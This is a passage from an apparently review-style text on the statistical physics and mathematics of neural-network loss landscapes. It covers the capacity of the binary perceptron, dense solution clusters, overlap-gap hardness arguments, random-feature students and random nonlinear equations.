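Mathematicians have studied the same question without assuming anything about $C_0$. In *On the Loss Landscape of a Class of Deep Neural Networks*, Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018) proved that certain networks have no bad local valleys. A local valley is a connected region where the loss stays below some level, and it is bad if the loss cannot get arbitrarily close to zero inside it. If there are no bad valleys, every starting point has a path along which the loss approaches zero without ever rising.

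Their theorem requires at least $P$ hidden neurons with direct connections to the output, one for each training example. These neurons may be in different layers. Nguyen and colleagues show that for almost every choice of the hidden weights, the table of these neurons' activities, with one row per example, has linearly independent rows. The output weights can then produce any desired outputs on the training set. Since cross-entropy is a convex function of the output weights, moving them in a straight line towards values that produce the desired outputs never takes the loss above its starting level. Every valley contains such hidden weights, so the landscape has no bad valleys.

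The condition requires a much larger network than the jamming threshold does. For 10,000 random labels, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues needed about 3,500 weights in total, whereas the theorem needs 10,000 neurons. The theorem covers smooth, strictly increasing activation functions such as the sigmoid, but not ReLUs, and it does not rule out flat local minima, from which no small step lowers the loss. The proof also suggests training a network by choosing the hidden weights at random and solving a linear system for the output weights. This gives zero training error, but Nguyen and colleagues found that the resulting networks predicted much worse than those trained by SGD.

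Experiments by Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025) support the picture of a connected bottom. In *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, they trained sigmoid networks with two hidden layers of 128 neurons on MNIST. Each network has about 118,000 weights for 60,000 images, which should put it far above $N^*$. They then retrained four of five finished networks with a gradually increasing penalty on the distance to the fifth. The networks moved towards it while their error stayed nearly constant. When they penalised the weights' distance from zero instead, the error rose in five marked jumps, each reducing accuracy on particular digits. These jumps occur as the penalty changes at a fixed load, so they are a different kind of transition from jamming and do not test the value of $N^*$.

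Adding weights does not remove every trap from ReLU networks. Christof and Kowalczyk (2022) proved in *On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima* that networks of any depth have a continuum of traps, however wide they are, if the activation function has a straight segment, every hidden layer has at least two neurons, and no linear function (plus a constant) fits the data. A trap occurs when the weights keep every neuron on its straight segment for all inputs, which makes the network compute a linear function, and that function is the best linear fit. Slightly different weights still give a linear function, so no small change can improve the fit, although a large change could. Kawaguchi's linear networks have no traps because the best linear fit is the best result they can achieve.

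An even simpler construction works for ReLU networks. One layer outputs zero on every input, so the network's output is constant, and that constant is chosen to minimize the loss. Christof and Kowalczyk's theorem assumes a loss such as the squared error, but this construction also gives a trap for the hinge loss whenever both labels occur in the data.

The traps are consistent with the jamming argument because each has very few effective weights: one for the constant output, and at most the input dimension plus one for the linear fit. The argument excludes traps only where the output remains sensitive to nearly all the weights, and Geiger, Spigler and colleagues say that a very poor starting point can lead to a trap. Such starting points fill whole regions of weight space, because if a layer outputs zero on all the data, small changes to its weights leave its output at zero, and gradient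 descent can adjust only the network's constant output. Whether a wide ReLU network avoids traps therefore depends on its initialisation as well as its size.

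## The perceptron with binary weights

With continuous weights and no margin, standard methods find a solution for the perceptron whenever one exists, because the problem is convex. This is no longer true if each weight can only be $+1$ or $-1$. The $2^N$ settings of the weights are the corners of a cube in $N$ dimensions, and the smallest change flips the sign of one weight. Physicists call this model the Ising perceptron, after a model of magnets whose spins take the same two values. The patterns and random labels are the same as before, so a solution must satisfy $w\cdot\xi^\mu\ge0$ for each of the $P=\alpha N$ patterns.

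### The number of solutions

Any given setting of the weights satisfies one constraint with probability ½, and all $P$ of them with probability $2^{-P}$. The expected number of solutions is therefore

$$2^N\cdot2^{-\alpha N}=2^{N(1-\alpha)} .$$

Above $\alpha=1$ the expected number of solutions tends to zero. The probability that a solution exists cannot exceed this number, so the capacity is at most 1.

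When the ratio of patterns to weights is below 1, however, a large expected number of solutions does not guarantee that one exists. With 1,000 weights and 900 patterns, the expected number is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, yet a typical training set has no solution. As in random 3-SAT, a few unusual cases account for the average. Huang (2024), in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron*, traces this to the one-sided constraints, which make all solutions lean in a common direction that depends on the patterns. In rare training sets, the patterns are unusually well aligned with one another, and there are exponentially more solutions. In the extreme case of identical patterns, half of all weight settings are solutions.

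Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard used the replica method in 1989 to calculate the typical number instead. Franchini, Concetti and Bardella (2026), in *The Constructive Cavity Method for the Ising Perceptron*, write out their formula. At zero margin, the logarithm of the typical number of solutions, per weight, is

$$\big\langle\ln 2\cosh(\sqrt{\hat q}\,z)\big\rangle_z+\alpha\,\Big\langle\ln H\Big(\frac{-\sqrt q\,z}{\sqrt{1-q}}\Big)\Big\rangle_z-\frac{\hat q(1-q)}{2},$$

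where $q$ is the overlap between two typical solutions, $\hat q$ is an auxiliary variable, and both take the values at which the expression is stationary. The function $H$ and the Gaussian average over $z$ are the same as in Gardner's calculation. Setting $q=\hat q=0$ gives $(1-\alpha)\ln2$, which is the logarithm of the expected number. The true $q$ is positive because the solutions lean the same way, and this lowers the result. It reaches zero at $\alpha\approx0.833$, and Krauth and Mézard predicted that this is the capacity.

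With continuous weights, the set of solutions shrinks to a point at capacity, so $q$ reaches 1. Applying that criterion to binary weights would give a capacity of $4/\pi\approx1.27$, which exceeds the upper bound of 1. Binary solutions run out while still far apart. Shmalo (2026), in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*, calculates $q=0.564$ at capacity, so two typical solutions differ in about 22% of their weights.

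### Proving the capacity

Early mathematical results toward this prediction, by Kim and Roche and by Talagrand, showed only that the capacity lies strictly between 0 and 1, as Xu recounts in *Sharp threshold for the Ising perceptron model* (2019).

Jian Ding and Nike Sun proved the lower bound in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron* (2018), subject to a numerical condition. The usual way to prove that solutions exist is to show that the mean of the squared number of solutions is not much larger than the square of the mean. This fails here because unusual training sets dominate both. Ding and Sun instead used a message-passing algorithm to estimate the centre of the solution set, and counted only solutions in suitable positions around it. The comparison works for these solutions, and shows that below 0.833 solutions exist with a probability that does not vanish as $N$ grows. Separate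 theorems, including Xu's, show that the transition is sharp, which raises this probability to nearly 1.

The upper bound must account for every solution. Huang compared the real problem with an artificial one, in which he chose the centre first and then drew patterns that fit it. He proved that any event that is exponentially unlikely in the artificial problem is also unlikely in the real one. Once the centre is fixed, the expected number of solutions reliably indicates whether any exist, and above 0.833 it is exponentially small. This last step also assumes that a certain function of two variables is never positive.

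That condition is hard to check by computer because the function is defined on an infinite plane, equals zero at one point, and approaches zero very slowly in some directions. Shmalo changed coordinates to fit the whole plane into a bounded region, then checked both conditions with interval arithmetic, which keeps strict bounds on every rounding error. If the calculation is correct, it completes the proof, but nobody had independently reproduced it when it appeared in July 2026. The calculation places the capacity between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600, both for Gaussian patterns and for the patterns of $+1$ and $-1$ that Krauth and Mézard had studied.

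### A teacher with binary weights

Now let a teacher with random binary weights generate the labels, so that a solution exists at every load. A student that differs from the teacher in a fraction $d$ of its weights has overlap $1-2d$ with it. By the rule from the first section, the two disagree on a new input with probability $\arccos(1-2d)/\pi$. The expected number of students at this distance that fit all $\alpha N$ examples is roughly

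$$\exp\Big\{N\Big[-d\ln d-(1-d)\ln(1-d)+\alpha\ln\Big(1-\tfrac1\pi\arccos(1-2d)\Big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

The first two terms count the ways to choose which weights differ, and the last reduces this count to the choices that agree with the teacher on every example.

Above $\alpha\approx1.45$, the exponent is negative at every distance greater than zero, so the teacher is the only solution. Just below this load, the remaining students in this count differ from the teacher in about 15% of their weights and have a test error of about 25%. The test error therefore drops abruptly to zero at this load, whereas with continuous weights the student approaches the teacher gradually.

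Here too the average overestimates the typical number of solutions. Zecchina and Perrupato report that the full calculation gives exponentially many solutions below $\alpha\approx1.25$ and only the teacher above it.

### Why typical solutions are isolated

The same formula shows that the teacher is isolated from other solutions even at lower loads. A perceptron with 10,000 weights at a load of 1 has 10,000 training examples. Reversing one of the teacher's weights changes the output on a fraction $2/(\pi\sqrt N)$ of inputs, or 0.64%, so the new perceptron misclassifies about 64 of the examples. The chance that it misclassifies none is about $e^{-64}$. With only 10,000 weights to choose from, it is practically certain that every single-weight reversal causes at least one error.

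Reversing more weights does not help at first. For a small fraction $d$ of reversed weights, the requirement to fit every example lowers the exponent in proportion to $\sqrt d$, while the number of choices raises it by only about $d\ln(1/d)$. At a load of 1, the exponent stays negative until $d$ reaches about 1.7%, so the nearest other solution typically differs from the teacher in at least 170 of the 10,000 weights. With continuous weights, a small enough change to the teacher would give another solution.

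By the Nishimori condition, the teacher is statistically the same as a solution picked at random, so typical solutions in this setting are isolated as well. In 2014, Haiping Huang (not the Huang of the capacity proof) and Yoshiyuki Kabashima reached the same conclusion for random labels. They used the replica method to count the solutions at each distance from a typical one, and found none nearby.

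Zecchina and Perrupato compare this landscape to a golf course, where the solutions are tiny holes, far apart, and the ground around them gives little indication of where they are. The landscape also has exponentially many local minima that violate a few constraints and trap Monte Carlo searches, which try random changes, usually accepting those that lower the loss and sometimes accepting others.

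Barbier (2026), in *When low-loss paths make a binary neuron trainable*, studies a symmetric version of the perceptron, described below, and reports that typical solutions become connected only when there are very few examples, of order $\sqrt N\ln N$. The calculation for a single weight explains this scale. With so few examples, reversing one weight makes a solution fail on only about $\ln N$ of them on average, and some of the $N$ possible reversals may cause no failures.

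### Algorithms that succeed anyway

Training can succeed, although this picture suggests that it should fail at any fixed load. In 2006, Alfredo Braunstein and Riccardo Zecchina stored random patterns at loads close to capacity in networks with $10^5$ to $10^6$ binary weights. Their algorithm passes messages between constraints and weights, and each message estimates which sign a weight should have. A reinforcement term gradually pushes every weight towards its currently estimated sign until all the signs are fixed.

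A simpler version followed in 2007, in work with Carlo Baldassi and Nicolas Brunel. Each binary weight is the sign of a hidden counter, and the algorithm adjusts the counters in small steps as it processes examples one at a time. A weight changes only when its counter crosses zero, so training can be gradual even though the weights jump between two values.

*Binary perceptron computational gap* (Stojnic, 2025) reports that the best available algorithms work up to loads between 0.75 and 0.77, which is at least 90% of the capacity. Typical solutions are isolated at these loads, so the algorithms must be finding atypical ones.

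### Local entropy and dense clusters

Baldassi, Zecchina and three colleagues proposed in 2015 that the algorithms find rare solutions with many others close by. To look for such solutions, they changed the way solutions are counted. Let $\mathcal N(\tilde w,d)$ be the number of solutions that differ from a reference solution $\tilde w$ in a fraction $d$ of the weights. The logarithm of this number, divided by $N$, is the local entropy of $\tilde w$ at distance $d$. In place of the plain number of solutions, they studied

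$$Z(d,y)=\sum_{\tilde w}\mathcal N(\tilde w,d)^{\,y},$$

where the sum runs over all solutions $\tilde w$.

At $y=0$, every solution counts equally, and isolated ones dominate the sum. A larger $y$ gives more weight to solutions with many neighbours. Suppose a million solutions each have one neighbour at distance $d$, and ten solutions each have a thousand. At $y=1$, the first group contributes $10^6$ to the sum and the second $10^4$. At $y=2$, the first group still contributes $10^6$, but the second contributes $10^7$ and dominates.

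The calculation also gives the logarithm of the number of reference solutions that dominate the sum. This logarithm cannot be negative, which limits how far $y$ can be raised. Baldassi and colleagues raised $y$ until the logarithm reached zero, which selects the densest neighbourhoods the method can describe.

They found dense clusters of solutions at every load up to capacity. Around the best reference solutions, the local entropy is positive at all small distances, which means that exponentially many other solutions lie nearby. Typical solutions have no others nearby. A plain count of solutions doesn't reveal the dense clusters because isolated solutions exponentially outnumber the solutions in them.

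Zecchina and Perrupato review later work on the internal structure of the clusters. Solutions with a large margin, which are rarer than ordinary ones and closer to each other, lie at the centres, and solutions with smaller margins surround them in nested layers. A solution with a large margin still gives the right answers after small changes to its weights, which explains why it has neighbours. It also tolerates small changes to the inputs, so a new input that resembles a training example should get the same answer as that example. One would therefore expect such solutions to predict well, and in the teacher version solutions from dense clusters do. A later section discusses the corresponding claim about flat minima in deep networks.

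The clusters seem to break up before the load reaches capacity. In a connected cluster, the number of solutions should keep growing with distance from the centre, because more weight settings lie further out. Above a load of about 0.77 with random labels, and about 1.1 with a teacher, the calculated local entropy no longer rises steadily with distance. Baldassi and colleagues took this as a sign that the densest clusters split into disconnected pieces, and conjectured that training above these loads becomes hard even for the best algorithms.

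The value for random labels agrees with the loads at which algorithms stop finding solutions, but several steps in its derivation are heuristic. The calculation assumes a single overlap between copies, and this assumption becomes inconsistent above the load it is used to identify. A local entropy that does not rise steadily is only indirect evidence that clusters break up, because it counts solutions at each distance without following paths between them. Even if the clusters do break up, this would not by itself show that no efficient algorithm can find the pieces.

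### The overlap gap property

The overlap gap property can be used to prove that a problem is hard for all stable algorithms. An algorithm is stable if a small change to the training set changes its output only slightly, as is the case for message passing run for a fixed number of rounds.

Replacing a little of the data at a time turns a training set A into an independent set B. A stable algorithm, run on every set along the way, changes its output only slightly at each step. The overlap between its output at each step and its output for A starts at 1 and ends low, because A and B are independent, and it passes through every value in between, apart from small jumps. If no solution for A has an overlap between, say, 0.6 and 0.8 with a solution for any of the other sets, the algorithm must fail on at least one set. At some step the overlap lands in this range, so the output at that step and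 the output for A can't both be solutions.

The argument works only if there is a gap in the distances between solutions of related training sets, and the gap must hold for all solutions, including rare ones. Below the break-up load, the dense clusters contain pairs of solutions at every small distance, so they can fill a gap that typical solutions would leave. Researchers have also strengthened the method by considering several solutions at once, which often reveals a gap at lower loads than considering pairs does.

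Efficient algorithms exist for some problems with an overlap gap. Gaussian elimination solves parity problems that have one, and for years researchers treated such algebraic methods as the only exceptions. Stojnic notes a later counterexample, the problem of finding the shortest path through a random network, which can also have an overlap gap although standard algorithms solve it quickly.

### What is proved for the symmetric perceptron

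Much more is known about a variant in which the weighted sum must be small in either direction:

$$\frac{|w\cdot\xi^\mu|}{\sqrt N}\le\kappa .$$

Here $\kappa$ is the width of the allowed band, so a larger $\kappa$ makes the problem easier, unlike the margin used so far. If $w$ is a solution, so is $-w$. The centre of the solution set is therefore always at zero, and the problem that spoiled the expected number disappears. If $p(\kappa)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian number lies between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$, the expected number of solutions is $2^N p(\kappa)^{\alpha N}$, and the capacity is simply the load at which it stops growing:

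$$\alpha_c(\kappa)=\frac{\ln2}{-\ln p(\kappa)} .$$

For $\kappa=1$ this gives 1.816.

In 2021, Will Perkins and Changji Xu proved that typical solutions of this model are isolated, under an assumption about the critical points of one explicit function. The distance from a typical solution to the nearest other one is proportional to $N$. Emmanuel Abbe, Shuangping Li and Allan Sly also proved isolation, and showed that rare clusters exist alongside the isolated solutions. At low enough loads, one cluster spans the whole cube, and an efficient algorithm finds solutions in it. Smaller clusters, with a diameter still proportional to $N$, exist at every load below capacity. These results prove the main idea of Baldassi and colleagues for this model, at least at low loads.

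Ahmed El Alaoui and David Gamarnik proved that, at any load, no stable algorithm can pick a solution approximately uniformly at random. Stable algorithms that do find solutions must therefore find atypical ones.

Gamarnik, Perkins, Xu and Eren Kızıldağ proved an overlap gap for groups of solutions well below capacity. When $\kappa$ is small, it begins at a load of the order of $\kappa^2\ln(1/\kappa)$ and rules out stable algorithms from there on. The best known algorithms work up to a load of the order of $\kappa^2$, so only a logarithmic factor separates what algorithms achieve from what is impossible for stable ones. The capacity is far higher than either. *Parametric RDT approach to computational gap of symmetric binary perceptron* derives an estimate for the algorithmic threshold at small $\kappa$,

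$$\kappa\approx1.2385\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{-\ln\alpha}},$$

which agrees exactly with an earlier local-entropy calculation. If we use it at $\kappa=0.1$, it gives a load of about 0.024, while solutions exist up to 0.274.

### Where efficient training stops

At ordinary values of $\kappa$, nobody has proved at what load efficient algorithms stop finding solutions, and recent estimates differ. Stojnic's estimates come from a method that replaces the original random problem with a simpler one involving nested Gaussian averages. Each level of nesting adds parameters, and one sequence of them normally has to decrease. With this requirement, the second level gives the exact capacity and further levels don't change it. When Stojnic dropped the requirement, new stationary points appeared at lower loads from the third level on, and these loads are his estimates. For the standard perceptron, the estimate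 fell to 0.7764 at the fifth level, and he expects it to settle between 0.775 and 0.776. For the symmetric perceptron at $\kappa=1$, it fell from 1.658 at the third level to 1.602 at the seventh.

He conjectures that these sequences converge to the algorithmic threshold. The main support is that the numerical values lie close to the loads at which local entropy predicts that dense clusters break up. No derivation connects the unordered parameters to what algorithms can do, and he found the stationary points by a partly manual search.

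Barbier asked more directly at which loads paths of solutions exist. He counted chains of solutions $w^0,w^1,w^2,\dots$, each with a fixed overlap $m$ with the next, and let $m$ approach 1, so that neighbouring solutions differ in a vanishing fraction of their weights. A local algorithm could follow such a chain without crossing a barrier. The unknowns in this calculation are the overlaps between all pairs of solutions along the chain.

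An earlier study had assumed that each solution in the chain depends only on its immediate neighbours. At $\kappa=1$, algorithms can reach these "no-memory" paths up to a load of about 0.74. Barbier allowed longer-range dependence, but only between widely spaced points on the chain, to keep the calculation manageable. Paths then existed up to a load of 0.98. As the load approached this value, the chains became straighter, meaning that solutions stayed similar over greater distances along the chain.

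The solutions on these paths also have an unusual distribution of weighted sums. In a typical solution, many patterns have weighted sums just inside the limits $\pm\kappa$, so reversing a few weights pushes some of these sums outside the limits. In solutions on the paths, most patterns have weighted sums away from the limits, and this is more pronounced in the middle of a path than at its ends.

| | Standard perceptron, zero margin | Symmetric perceptron, κ = 1 |
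|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 0.833 | 1.816 |
| Break-up of dense clusters (local entropy) | 0.77 to 0.78 | 1.58 |
| Stojnic's estimate | 0.775 to 0.776 | 1.59 to 1.60 |
| End of Barbier's paths | not calculated | 0.98 |

For the symmetric perceptron, Barbier's value is only about 60% of the other two estimates, perhaps partly because a path is a stricter requirement than having neighbours. Barbier makes this point about a different estimate, based on the overlap gap, which concerns when the most robust solutions have others at every distance from them. He considers that estimate too high because those other solutions can exist without any path leading to them. The same objection applies to local entropy. But his own calculation weights every chain equally, so it describes the most numerous chains. Rarer chains could exist at higher loads, just as dense clusters exist where typical solutions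 are isolated, and Barbier leaves this possibility open.

Stojnic's experiments support the higher values. His algorithm for the symmetric perceptron treats the weights as real numbers inside the cube and runs gradient descent on a loss that rises steeply near the limits. Another term pushes the weights towards the corners, and the algorithm finally keeps only their signs. Over a wide range of $\kappa$, its results came close to his fourth-level estimate, which at $\kappa=1$ lies between 1.60 and 1.66. If this holds for large networks, efficient training remains possible far beyond a load of 0.98. However, the algorithm typically needed a few hundred restarts, and up to 2,000, and he could use it only on moderately sized problems when $\kappa$ was large. In a small system, many restarts can find solutions that a local search would almost never reach in a large one. Runs at a fixed load between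 0.98 and 1.58, with increasing $N$ and a fixed number of restarts, would be a better test.

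## A binary-weight network with more weights than examples

A binary perceptron has one weight per input number, so adding weights also changes the task by making the inputs longer and giving the student more teacher weights to discover. To isolate the effect of extra weights, Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning through atypical "phase transitions" in overparameterized neural networks*, studied a student whose size is independent of the task.

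### A student that sees random features

Each input $\xi$ consists of $D$ independent Gaussian numbers. A teacher perceptron with $D$ random weights, each $+1$ or $-1$, supplies the label. The student does not see the input directly. A fixed first layer of $N$ units turns it into $N$ features,

$$\tilde\xi_i=\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt D}\sum_{k=1}^{D}F_{ki}\,\xi_k\Big),$$

where the $F_{ki}$ are independent Gaussian random numbers that never change. The student is a binary perceptron that acts on these features. Its output is the sign of $\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_i w_i\tilde\xi_i$, and training adjusts only the $N$ weights $w_i=\pm1$.

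With $P$ training examples, three ratios describe the problem. The load $\alpha=P/N$ is the number of examples per trainable weight, $\alpha_T=P/D$ is the number of examples per input dimension, and $\alpha_D=D/N$ is the ratio of the input dimension to the number of trainable weights in the student. Any two determine the third, because $\alpha=\alpha_T\alpha_D$. Increasing $N$ with $P$ and $D$ fixed lowers the load without changing the teacher or the examples. In this section, over-parameterisation means the number of weights per example, $1/\alpha$.

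Each feature contains a little information about the label. Suppose we knew the teacher and set each $w_i$ to $+1$ if feature $i$ tends to agree with it and to $-1$ otherwise. The student's weighted sum would then be about

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac ND}\;u+z,$$

where $u$ is the teacher's weighted sum and $z$ is Gaussian noise with variance 1. This student would give a wrong answer on 32% of new inputs for $N=D$, 15% for $N=10D$ and 5% for $N=100D$. A student with more features can imitate the teacher more closely, but it cannot copy the teacher exactly. Unlike the student in the previous section, it may therefore have no solution.

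### Adding weights at fixed data

Baldassi and colleagues calculated the typical number of solutions with the replica method, assuming the same overlap between every pair of copies. Their results include the case $\alpha_T=2$, which means two examples per input number, or 2,000 examples for an input of 1,000 numbers.

| Trainable weights | Load α | Predicted solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than about 1,910 | Above 1.045 | None |
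| About 1,910 to 2,210 | 1.045 to 0.906 | Typical ones isolated, dense clusters disconnected |
| More than about 2,210 | Below 0.906 | A large connected dense cluster, along with the isolated ones |

The first boundary is the satisfiability threshold, which Baldassi and colleagues call the interpolation threshold. The second is the local-entropy threshold, which takes about 15% more weights to reach. When there are very few examples per input number, the labels are effectively random for the student, and the two thresholds approach those of the ordinary binary perceptron with random labels, 0.833 and 0.77, which are about 8% apart.

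To locate the second threshold, they calculated the local entropy of reference solutions with a given margin. If the load is low enough, the local entropy around large-margin references grows steadily with distance, so these references lie in a dense region that extends far through weight space. At $\alpha_T=8$ and $\alpha=0.5$, for example, the largest possible margin is about 0.847, and solutions with this margin have the most neighbours.

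As the load rises, the local entropy eventually stops growing steadily with distance, even for the solutions with the largest margin. Baldassi and colleagues take this load as the local-entropy threshold. Their criterion is simpler and stricter than the search over all reference solutions described in the previous section. It probably puts the threshold at slightly too low a load, although they expect the error to be too small for their experiments to detect. Adding weights lowers the load, and new solutions appear that connect previously separate dense clusters.

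### Which algorithms fit the data

Baldassi and colleagues ran four algorithms on 603 examples, each with an input of 201 numbers, so $\alpha_T=3$. The first, simulated annealing, reverses one weight at a time while the temperature gradually falls, and is meant to find typical low-energy configurations. The second, focusing belief propagation, is a message-passing algorithm steered towards the region with the most solutions. The third, the algorithm with hidden counters from the previous section, is a fast approximation to focusing belief propagation. The fourth, BinaryNet, adapts gradient descent to binary weights.

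None of the four algorithms fitted the data between the two thresholds. This agrees with the prediction, but the test was small. With 603 examples, the thresholds lie at several hundred weights, and the gap between them spans fewer than 100 weights if it is about as wide as at $\alpha_T=2$. A better algorithm might also succeed where these four failed. In their 2026 review of the model, Zecchina and Perrupato still describe the difficulty of this region as a conjecture.

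Below the local-entropy threshold, simulated annealing succeeded only because the networks were small. When Baldassi and colleagues increased $D$ from 51 to 401 and kept the ratios fixed, annealing became less able to find solutions. The other three algorithms were only mildly sensitive to size. According to Zecchina and Perrupato, an algorithm that targets typical solutions needs time exponential in $N$ even in the easy phase.

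### Good and spurious solutions in the same network

The solutions that simulated annealing did find predicted badly, and their test error agreed with the replica calculation for typical solutions. Solving the equations of Baldassi and colleagues for $\alpha_T=3$ and an unlimited number of weights gives the following values.

| Student | Test error |
|---|---|
| Typical solution without a margin | About 29% |
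| Typical solution among those with a margin of at least 1 | About 21% |
| Majority vote of all solutions without a margin | About 15% |

With many weights per example, focusing belief propagation found single solutions that predicted about as well as the majority vote. In a separate comparison with 20 weights per example, BinaryNet and the hidden-counter algorithm also predicted much better than simulated annealing.

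The vote helps because typical solutions make largely independent errors. With unlimited weights, two typical solutions have an overlap of zero, although both fit the same data. On new inputs, about 54% of the variance of a typical solution's weighted sum is specific to that solution, and the vote averages it out. For solutions with a margin of at least 1, the share is only about 24%. Solutions in the middle of a dense region seem to resemble the average of many solutions, so a single one gets most of the benefit of a vote.

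Adding weights increases the number of spurious solutions. In the limit of many weights, each further weight doubles the total number of solutions, and nearly all of them still have a test error of about 29%. Baldassi and colleagues found that these solutions remain isolated even as the number of weights grows without limit. There are also exponentially many good solutions, but they make up an exponentially small share of the total, so a solution picked uniformly at random would almost certainly be spurious.

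Success in the easy phase therefore depends on which solutions an algorithm finds. Baldassi and colleagues tested this at $\alpha_T=5$ by slightly changing the weights of trained students and measuring how fast the training error rose. Solutions from a zero-temperature Monte Carlo search, which never accepts a change that raises the training error, stayed sharp however many weights the student had, meaning that small changes caused errors. Solutions from the hidden-counter algorithm and from belief propagation became flatter as the student grew. The calculation describes which solutions exist but not the paths the algorithms take, so it does not explain why some algorithms reach the dense region. Baldassi and colleagues describe a theory of why they do as an open problem.

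The test error in this model falls steadily as weights are added, for every type of solution calculated. It has no peak where the student first fits its data, unlike the test error of the deep networks in the section on jamming. This may be because weights of $\pm1$ cannot grow to produce the very large outputs that Geiger, Jacot and colleagues attribute the peak to.

### Continuous weights

Baldassi and colleagues next gave the student continuous weights and another layer but kept the random features. They divided the $N$ features among nine hidden neurons, each with its own trainable weights, and the neurons' majority vote gave the answer. With 10,005 examples and inputs of 2,001 numbers, stochastic gradient descent and focusing belief propagation both began to succeed at about 3,600 weights, or 2.8 examples per weight.

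At that point, gradient descent from different random starts still reached solutions far apart from each other. Baldassi and colleagues infer that the algorithms had already passed the interpolation threshold, because in a convex problem the solutions would shrink to a single point there. In a non-convex problem, however, separate clusters of solutions can each shrink to a point while remaining far apart. The experiment is compatible with a gap between the two thresholds but doesn't establish one, because they did not calculate this network's interpolation threshold.

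*Typical and atypical solutions in non-convex neural networks* (Baldassi, Malatesta and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the local-entropy threshold limits training when the weights are continuous. It compared binary-weight and continuous-weight perceptrons at negative margins, with random labels and no feature layer. Both have rare, dense regions of solutions that appear to break up at a certain load. But with continuous weights, even typical solutions have others around them at every distance, and this holds up to capacity.

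This difference affects what algorithms can do. In tests with 1,000 weights, no algorithm found solutions for the binary perceptron above the local-entropy threshold, and focusing belief propagation stopped finding them almost exactly at the threshold. With continuous weights, both focusing belief propagation and stochastic gradient descent found solutions above it. At a margin of −0.5, the threshold lies at a load of about 4.2. Below that load, the shortest path on the sphere between two solutions from gradient descent had almost no errors, but above it a barrier appeared. The threshold therefore marks a change in how solutions are arranged for both kinds of weights, but it coincides with the end of efficient training only when the weights are binary.

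The 2023 results suggested that algorithms might reach capacity when the weights are continuous. Later, longer runs by Annesi, Malatesta and Zamponi, described in the section on continuous weights, stopped clearly short of capacity. An algorithmic gap may therefore exist in continuous models too, but the local-entropy threshold does not locate it. That threshold is uncertain at very negative margins, because its calculation assumes a single overlap between the reference solutions, and this assumption fails there.

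The 2023 paper also tested prediction, using a zero-margin teacher and students trained at a negative margin. Students in wide, flat regions predicted well when tested at zero margin, even when the training margin was so negative that the data constrained them only weakly. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) cites similar calculations for one- and two-layer networks with continuous weights, in which rare wide minima coexist with many more narrow ones.

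### Networks that learn their own features

Deep networks learn their features from the data, which a model with a fixed first layer does not capture. The two thresholds have not been calculated for networks that learn their features, so the comparison depends on experiments. Baldassi and colleagues trained all layers of a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data, and counted it as fitting the data if it misclassified at most one training image. Stochastic gradient descent first succeeded when the parameter that sets the number of filters per layer reached 50. Adam, a variant that adapts the step size for each weight, first succeeded at 60, or with roughly 40% more weights.

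Comparing two such networks directly would be misleading, because reordering the neurons in a layer changes the weights but not the output. Baldassi and colleagues therefore matched the neurons of the two networks first. They also rescaled the weights, because some rescalings of a ReLU network leave its output unchanged too. Even then, solutions from different starting points were far apart when training first succeeded. Small random changes to their weights caused almost no training errors. The same was true of fully connected networks with five hidden layers, trained to tell odd from even MNIST digits.

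These experiments are consistent with a large flat region, but they locate only the point where a particular training method begins to work. They do not show whether smaller deep networks have solutions that training misses. They also include only solutions that training found, so they cannot show whether spurious solutions outnumber good ones in a deep network, a question for a later section.

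## Random nonlinear equations

Most of the constraints so far were inequalities, but in regression every constraint is an equation. A solvable model of this case replaces the network with random functions. It asks for a vector $x$ of $N$ real numbers, with $\sum_i x_i^2=N$, that solves

$$V_k(x)=V_0\quad\text{for } k=1,\dots,M .$$

The numbers $x_i$ correspond to the weights, each equation to a training example, and the target $V_0$ to its label. The load is $\alpha=M/N$, and the loss is the squared error, $\frac12\sum_k\big(V_k(x)-V_0\big)^2$.

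The functions $V_k$ are independent and Gaussian with mean zero. The covariance between the values of one function at two points depends only on the overlap $q$ of the points, through a function $f(q)$. The simplest nonlinear example is quadratic:

$$V_k(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i<j}J^{k}_{ij}\,x_i\,x_j,\qquad f(q)=\frac{q^2}{2},$$

where the $J^k_{ij}$ are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1. At a random $x$, the values $V_k(x)$ scatter around zero with variance $f(1)=\frac12$. A target near zero is therefore easy to reach, while a large $V_0$ requires all $M$ functions to be unusually large at the same point.

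### From encryption to living tissue

In 2019, Yan Fyodorov introduced a version of this problem as a model of encryption, in which someone uses least squares to recover a hidden signal from more equations than unknowns. Fyodorov and Tublin then removed the hidden signal and solved the case of linear functions with random targets.

*A continuous constraint satisfaction problem for the rigidity transition in confluent tissues* (Urbani, 2022) uses nonlinear functions and fewer equations than unknowns to model tissues whose cells fill space without gaps. In the usual tissue models, each cell has a target area and perimeter, and the energy is a sum of squared deviations from these targets. If all cells can reach their targets, they can rearrange without raising the energy, and the tissue is liquid. Otherwise it is solid. Urbani replaced the areas and perimeters with random functions. In this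 model, the tissue becomes solid at the satisfiability threshold.

### How the model differs from a network

Although the model gives every example the same label, it corresponds to regression with random labels. Urbani showed that independent Gaussian targets with variance $V_0^2$ lead to the same phase diagram. Because the $M$ functions are statistically identical Gaussians, a rotation that mixes them leaves their statistics unchanged, and it can turn any list of targets into any other list with the same sum of squares.

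Montanari and Subag (2023) point out in *Solving systems of Random Equations via First and Second-Order Optimization Algorithms* that independent training examples also give independent, identically distributed functions of the weights. But in a network these functions are not Gaussian, and their covariance does not depend on the overlap alone. For example, reordering the hidden neurons leaves the outputs identical even if the new weights have a low overlap with the old ones. In the quadratic model, by contrast, the values at two points with zero overlap are independent. As in the spin-glass mapping, $x$ has a fixed length, unlike the weights of a real network.

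This cost keeps the load as a parameter and can reach exactly zero, unlike the spin-glass energy of Choromanska and colleagues. Montanari and Subag note that the minimum of a Gaussian energy of that kind has zero probability of being exactly zero, so such an energy cannot describe over-parameterised training.

### The solutions as flat canyons

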